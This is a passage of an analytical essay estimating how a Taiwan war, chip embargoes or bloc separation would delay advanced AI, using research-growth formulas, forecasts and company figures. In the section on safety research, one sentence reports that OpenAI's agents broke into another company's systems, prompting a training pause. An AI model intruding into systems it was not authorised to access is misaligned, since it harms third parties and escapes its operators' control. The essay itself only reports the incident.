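| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |

The Manifold odds imply a risk of about 11% a year. The post's writer thinks the figure for 2027 is a bit high and has bet against it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a superforecaster group's estimate of 14% over five years, or about 3% a year.

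Some AI forecasters expect major advances before most of that risk has built up. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found AI advancing about 70–90% as fast as the group's scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. But the group assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts leave out a war over Taiwan.

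If the yearly risk of invasion stays constant from the end of 2026, the chance that an invasion comes before advanced AI depends on when that AI would otherwise arrive.

| Advanced AI would otherwise arrive at the end of | Invasion first, at 3% a year | Invasion first, at 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 37% |
| 2035 | 24% | 65% |
| 2045 | 44% | 89% |

If advanced AI is only a few years away, it will probably arrive before a war over Taiwan. If it is 20 years away, a war could easily come first, but there would also be more time to build chip factories elsewhere. An invasion would delay AI for decades only if factories outside Taiwan also shut down and stayed closed. Even if AI arrived first, it would still depend on trade for new chips as the old ones failed. If a war then disrupted the chip industry, AI could help rebuild it only for as long as the installed chips lasted.

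## How separation changes the date of a transformative technology

Most kinds of separation affect some countries more than others, but they also affect when anyone first gets a *transformative technology*, meaning one that would change economic growth or military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. For example, a war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI everywhere, because nearly all developers rely on the same chip factories.

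### Whose date?

People who say that decoupling delays a technology may mean that a particular country gets it later, or that the first country to get it does so later. Others care mostly about the gap between the first country and the second. A policy can move the two dates and the gap in different directions.

| Policy | Country A gets it | Country B gets it | First date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
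| No new policy | 2030 | 2032 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Both seal their borders | 2031 | 2035 | 2031 | 4 years |
| They share their research | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Both agree to slow down | 2035 | 2036 | 2035 | 1 year |
| A alone stops work for five years | 2035 | 2032 | 2032 | 3 years |

Complete separation doubles A's lead over B but delays the technology in both countries. A government that fears B might accept the delay in exchange for the larger lead, but a patient waiting for a cure would not. Sharing research narrows the gap and brings forward the date when the first country develops the technology, which leaves less time to make it safe.

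In the last row, A stops for five years but delays the first date by only two, because B gets there instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) cites the AI company Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, makes a similar argument about countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making AI safe requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. Such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

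Some proposals address both when a technology first arrives and the gap between countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 while spreading power over more companies and countries, which would narrow the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, hopes coordination could gain "an extra year or two" without the United States losing its lead.

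### When research effort nearly triples every year

The earlier examples of isolation assumed that research effort grows by 4% a year. The inputs to AI grow much faster, and this changes which losses matter most.

Suppose that effective research effort multiplies by 2.7 a year and that a connected world would reach some goal in three years. In the formula, *n* = ln 2.7 = 0.99. The total work needed, counted in years of work at today's level, is

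(2.7³ − 1) / 0.99 = 18.8

A country that keeps 70% of world effort after a split needs a time *t* such that

e^(0.99t) = 1 + (2.7³ − 1) / 0.7 = 27.7

which gives *t* = 3.34 years, a delay of about four months. If the country instead keeps all its partners but the growth rate of effort halves, the condition becomes

(e^(0.497t) − 1) / 0.497 = 18.8

and *t* is 4.7 years. If growth stops altogether, the work simply takes 18.8 years.

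| What changes | Time to reach the goal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 years | None |
| Country loses 30% of the effort | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| Country loses 70% of the effort | 4.2 years | 14 months |
| Growth rate of effort halves | 4.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Growth stops | 18.8 years | 15.8 years |

When effort grows this fast, two-thirds of the work falls in the third year. If a country loses 30% of the effort today, a little over four months of growth brings it back to the previous world total, well before most of the work is due. If its effort stops growing, however, it never reaches the much higher level planned for the third year.

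The difference is even larger for a more distant goal. If the goal is ten years away, losing 30% of the effort still delays it by about four months, but halving the growth rate delays it by almost nine years.

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows how much research advanced AI still needs, and the formula assumes that doubling the effort doubles the output of ideas. It also treats the loss of partners and the loss of growth as separate events, but a country that loses its foreign chip suppliers may suffer both.

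### How fast the inputs to AI are growing

A growth factor of 2.7 is within the range of current measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

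The choice among these growth factors has little effect on the delay from losing partners. A country that keeps 70% of the effort reaches the three-year goal 4.4 months late with a growth factor of 2.5 and 2.6 months late with a factor of 5. If growth stopped, reaching the goal would take 16 years with a factor of 2.5 and 77 years with a factor of 5.

Losing half the growth rate is also realistic. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, spending must grow about 1.7 times a year. A country that kept raising its spending at that rate but could never get better chips would lose about 44% of its growth rate. An embargo on chipmaking machines would push a country toward that loss, unless its own chips kept improving.

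Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same idea production function to this kind of loss, with computing power as the research input. They measured progress by an AI agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon, so a goal three years away takes six years instead of 4.7. The delay is longer because training a model requires computing power as well as ideas, and because they assume that research slows immediately rather than gradually.

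OpenAI's plans implied slower growth in computing power from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues put those plans into the model and found that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

The model assumes that researchers, human or artificial, cannot speed up progress without more computing power. Better software might make up for some missing chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that software improvements cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten for this factor, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

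But some of these gains may depend on having more computing to begin with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If leading models show the same pattern, a country that stops adding chips also loses part of its software progress. The experiments used tiny models, though, and Epoch AI points out that AI improved a great deal over the year to February 2026 even though training runs grew little. Better data may explain that improvement.

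### Can rivalry make up for lost partners?

If the world splits into two sealed blocs, each has to rediscover what the other has already found. Fear of the other bloc may also make each spend more on research. The technology will first appear sooner than it would have without the split only if the extra spending outweighs the duplication.

Suppose the leading bloc has a share *s* of the world's effort and multiplies that effort by *m* on the day of the split. It avoids any delay if *m* · *s* = 1, so *m* must be 1/*s*. This holds even if researchers often duplicate one another's work, because the bloc then has exactly as much effort as the connected world had. If a fraction *q* of the other bloc's ideas leaks in, and the other bloc doesn't raise its effort, the condition is

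m = [1 − q(1 − s)] / s

| Leading bloc's share | Increase needed with no leaks | Increase needed if half of ideas leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 43% | 21% |
| 90% | 11% | 6% |

A bloc can't raise its effort immediately, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, one of the largest kind, takes about two years to build. If a bloc with 70% of the effort gets nothing from its extra spending until the third year, it needs 65% more effort in that year to finish on time. Or it could increase its effort by a factor of 3.2 each year from the start, instead of 2.7.

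The space race shows that governments can raise spending by more than this when they fear a rival. NASA's annual budget rose more than tenfold between 1960 and 1965, growing by a factor of roughly 1.6 each year. But the budget began to fall before the first Moon landing in 1969, so rivalry may not sustain spending on a goal that is decades away.

AI spending is already growing faster than NASA's budget did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this growth comes from companies competing for customers, and most of that spending would probably happen even if China had no AI industry. Whether the 1/*s* condition is met depends on how much more companies would spend because of a split, which nobody seems to have measured. When companies already buy nearly every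 chip that factories can make, extra spending driven by fear might raise chip prices more than it increases research.

Rivalry also affects the gap between the blocs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing AI model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a bloc with a tenth of the leader's computing could match the leader's current model in 7 to 10 months, which is similar to the gap between Chinese and American models. But part of this speed may come from *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the leading bloc kept its models' outputs from its rival, it could widen the gap without developing the technology any sooner.

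Separation may set back safety research more than other research. Suppose the leading bloc, with 70% of the world's effort, raises spending on AI capabilities by 43% but adds nothing for safety. Advanced AI then arrives on the original date, but after 30% less safety research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

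Governments could avoid this loss by continuing to publish safety research while restricting other work. They have a reason to do so, because a rival's AI accident could hurt them too. Developers also sometimes wait for better safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. If developers always waited, sharing less safety research would delay the technology rather than make it less safe. The employees' statement suggests that many of them don't expect developers to keep waiting during a race.

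### Can AI replace foreign researchers?

A country cut off from foreign researchers might use AI to do their work. AI already does a good deal of research inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Agent time isn't equivalent to human time, since agents can work for hours and fail. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

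Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, though people still supervised that work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026).

Such figures measure activity, and a company can write far more code without making faster progress. METR, an independent evaluator, therefore spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence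 that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot check it.

If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research 1.8 times as fast. If output rises in proportion to effort, that speedup would make up for losing colleagues who did 44% of the work, and the country would advance as fast as the connected world did before AI. But the lost colleagues would have been using AI too, so the country would still advance more slowly than with them.

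AI changes the cost of separation mainly by changing what counts as a country's share of research. Every AI researcher runs on chips and electricity. As AI does more of the work, a country's share depends less on how many scientists it has and more on how much computing it can run. The appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper combines the two inputs as

research effort = (computing)^(1−w) · (people)^w

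where *w* is the weight of people. The table uses this to compare two invented countries after a complete split. One has 70% of the world's computing and 30% of its researchers, and the other has the reverse. Combined effort grows 2.7 times a year, and the goal was three years away.

| Weight of people (*w*) | Delay with 70% of computing, 30% of researchers | Delay with 30% of computing, 70% of researchers |
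|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 14 months |

The country with more researchers has the advantage when people matter most, but it loses 14 months when AI does everything, while the other country loses only four. A shift from people to AI would benefit the United States, which has more chips, for as long as it can get new ones. China's spare electricity would be of limited use without enough chips. The shift would also make losing foreign scientists less harmful to both countries and losing a Dutch or Taiwanese supplier more harmful.

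OpenAI's staff say computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI systems build their own successors and only computing power limits the pace.

That scenario has not arrived. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. At Anthropic, human code review had become the new bottleneck. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even after full automation, progress could be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. If so, the country with twice as many chips would get less than twice as much research.

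The company figures also cover only research done on a computer. An AI system can suggest a better mirror coating, but somebody still has to make the mirror. Foreign specialists will be harder to replace in chipmaking equipment, vaccines or jet engines than in software.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay lasts at least six weeks and applies to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In the AI Futures Project's model, the resulting median delay to dangerous AI capabilities is only two to three days, rather than the six weeks that simple arithmetic suggests, though Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low.

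The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. A company can also move its chips to different work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, the number of chips assigned to them for one kind of training fell by 59% the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

The isolation formula gives a similar answer for a different reason. Suppose all research in the three-year example stopped for six weeks at the start, while companies kept adding chips as planned. When research resumed, effort would be as high as if it had never stopped. By the end of the three years, effort would be almost 20 times today's level, so researchers could make up the lost work in just over two days. If the pause also delayed every new chip and data centre by six weeks, the whole schedule would slip by six weeks. The close match with the AI Futures Project's figure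 is partly luck, since its model includes AI's contribution to research and simulates a much narrower pause.

Repeated delays set a technology back further. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that applying this to every new model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. All these estimates are very uncertain.

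A bloc with weaker AI is in a similar position if its rival keeps the best models to itself. The weaker bloc has to do its research with models that are months behind, and this handicap recurs with each new generation of models. A brief interruption in trade would do much less harm if the supply of chips soon returned to its previous trend.
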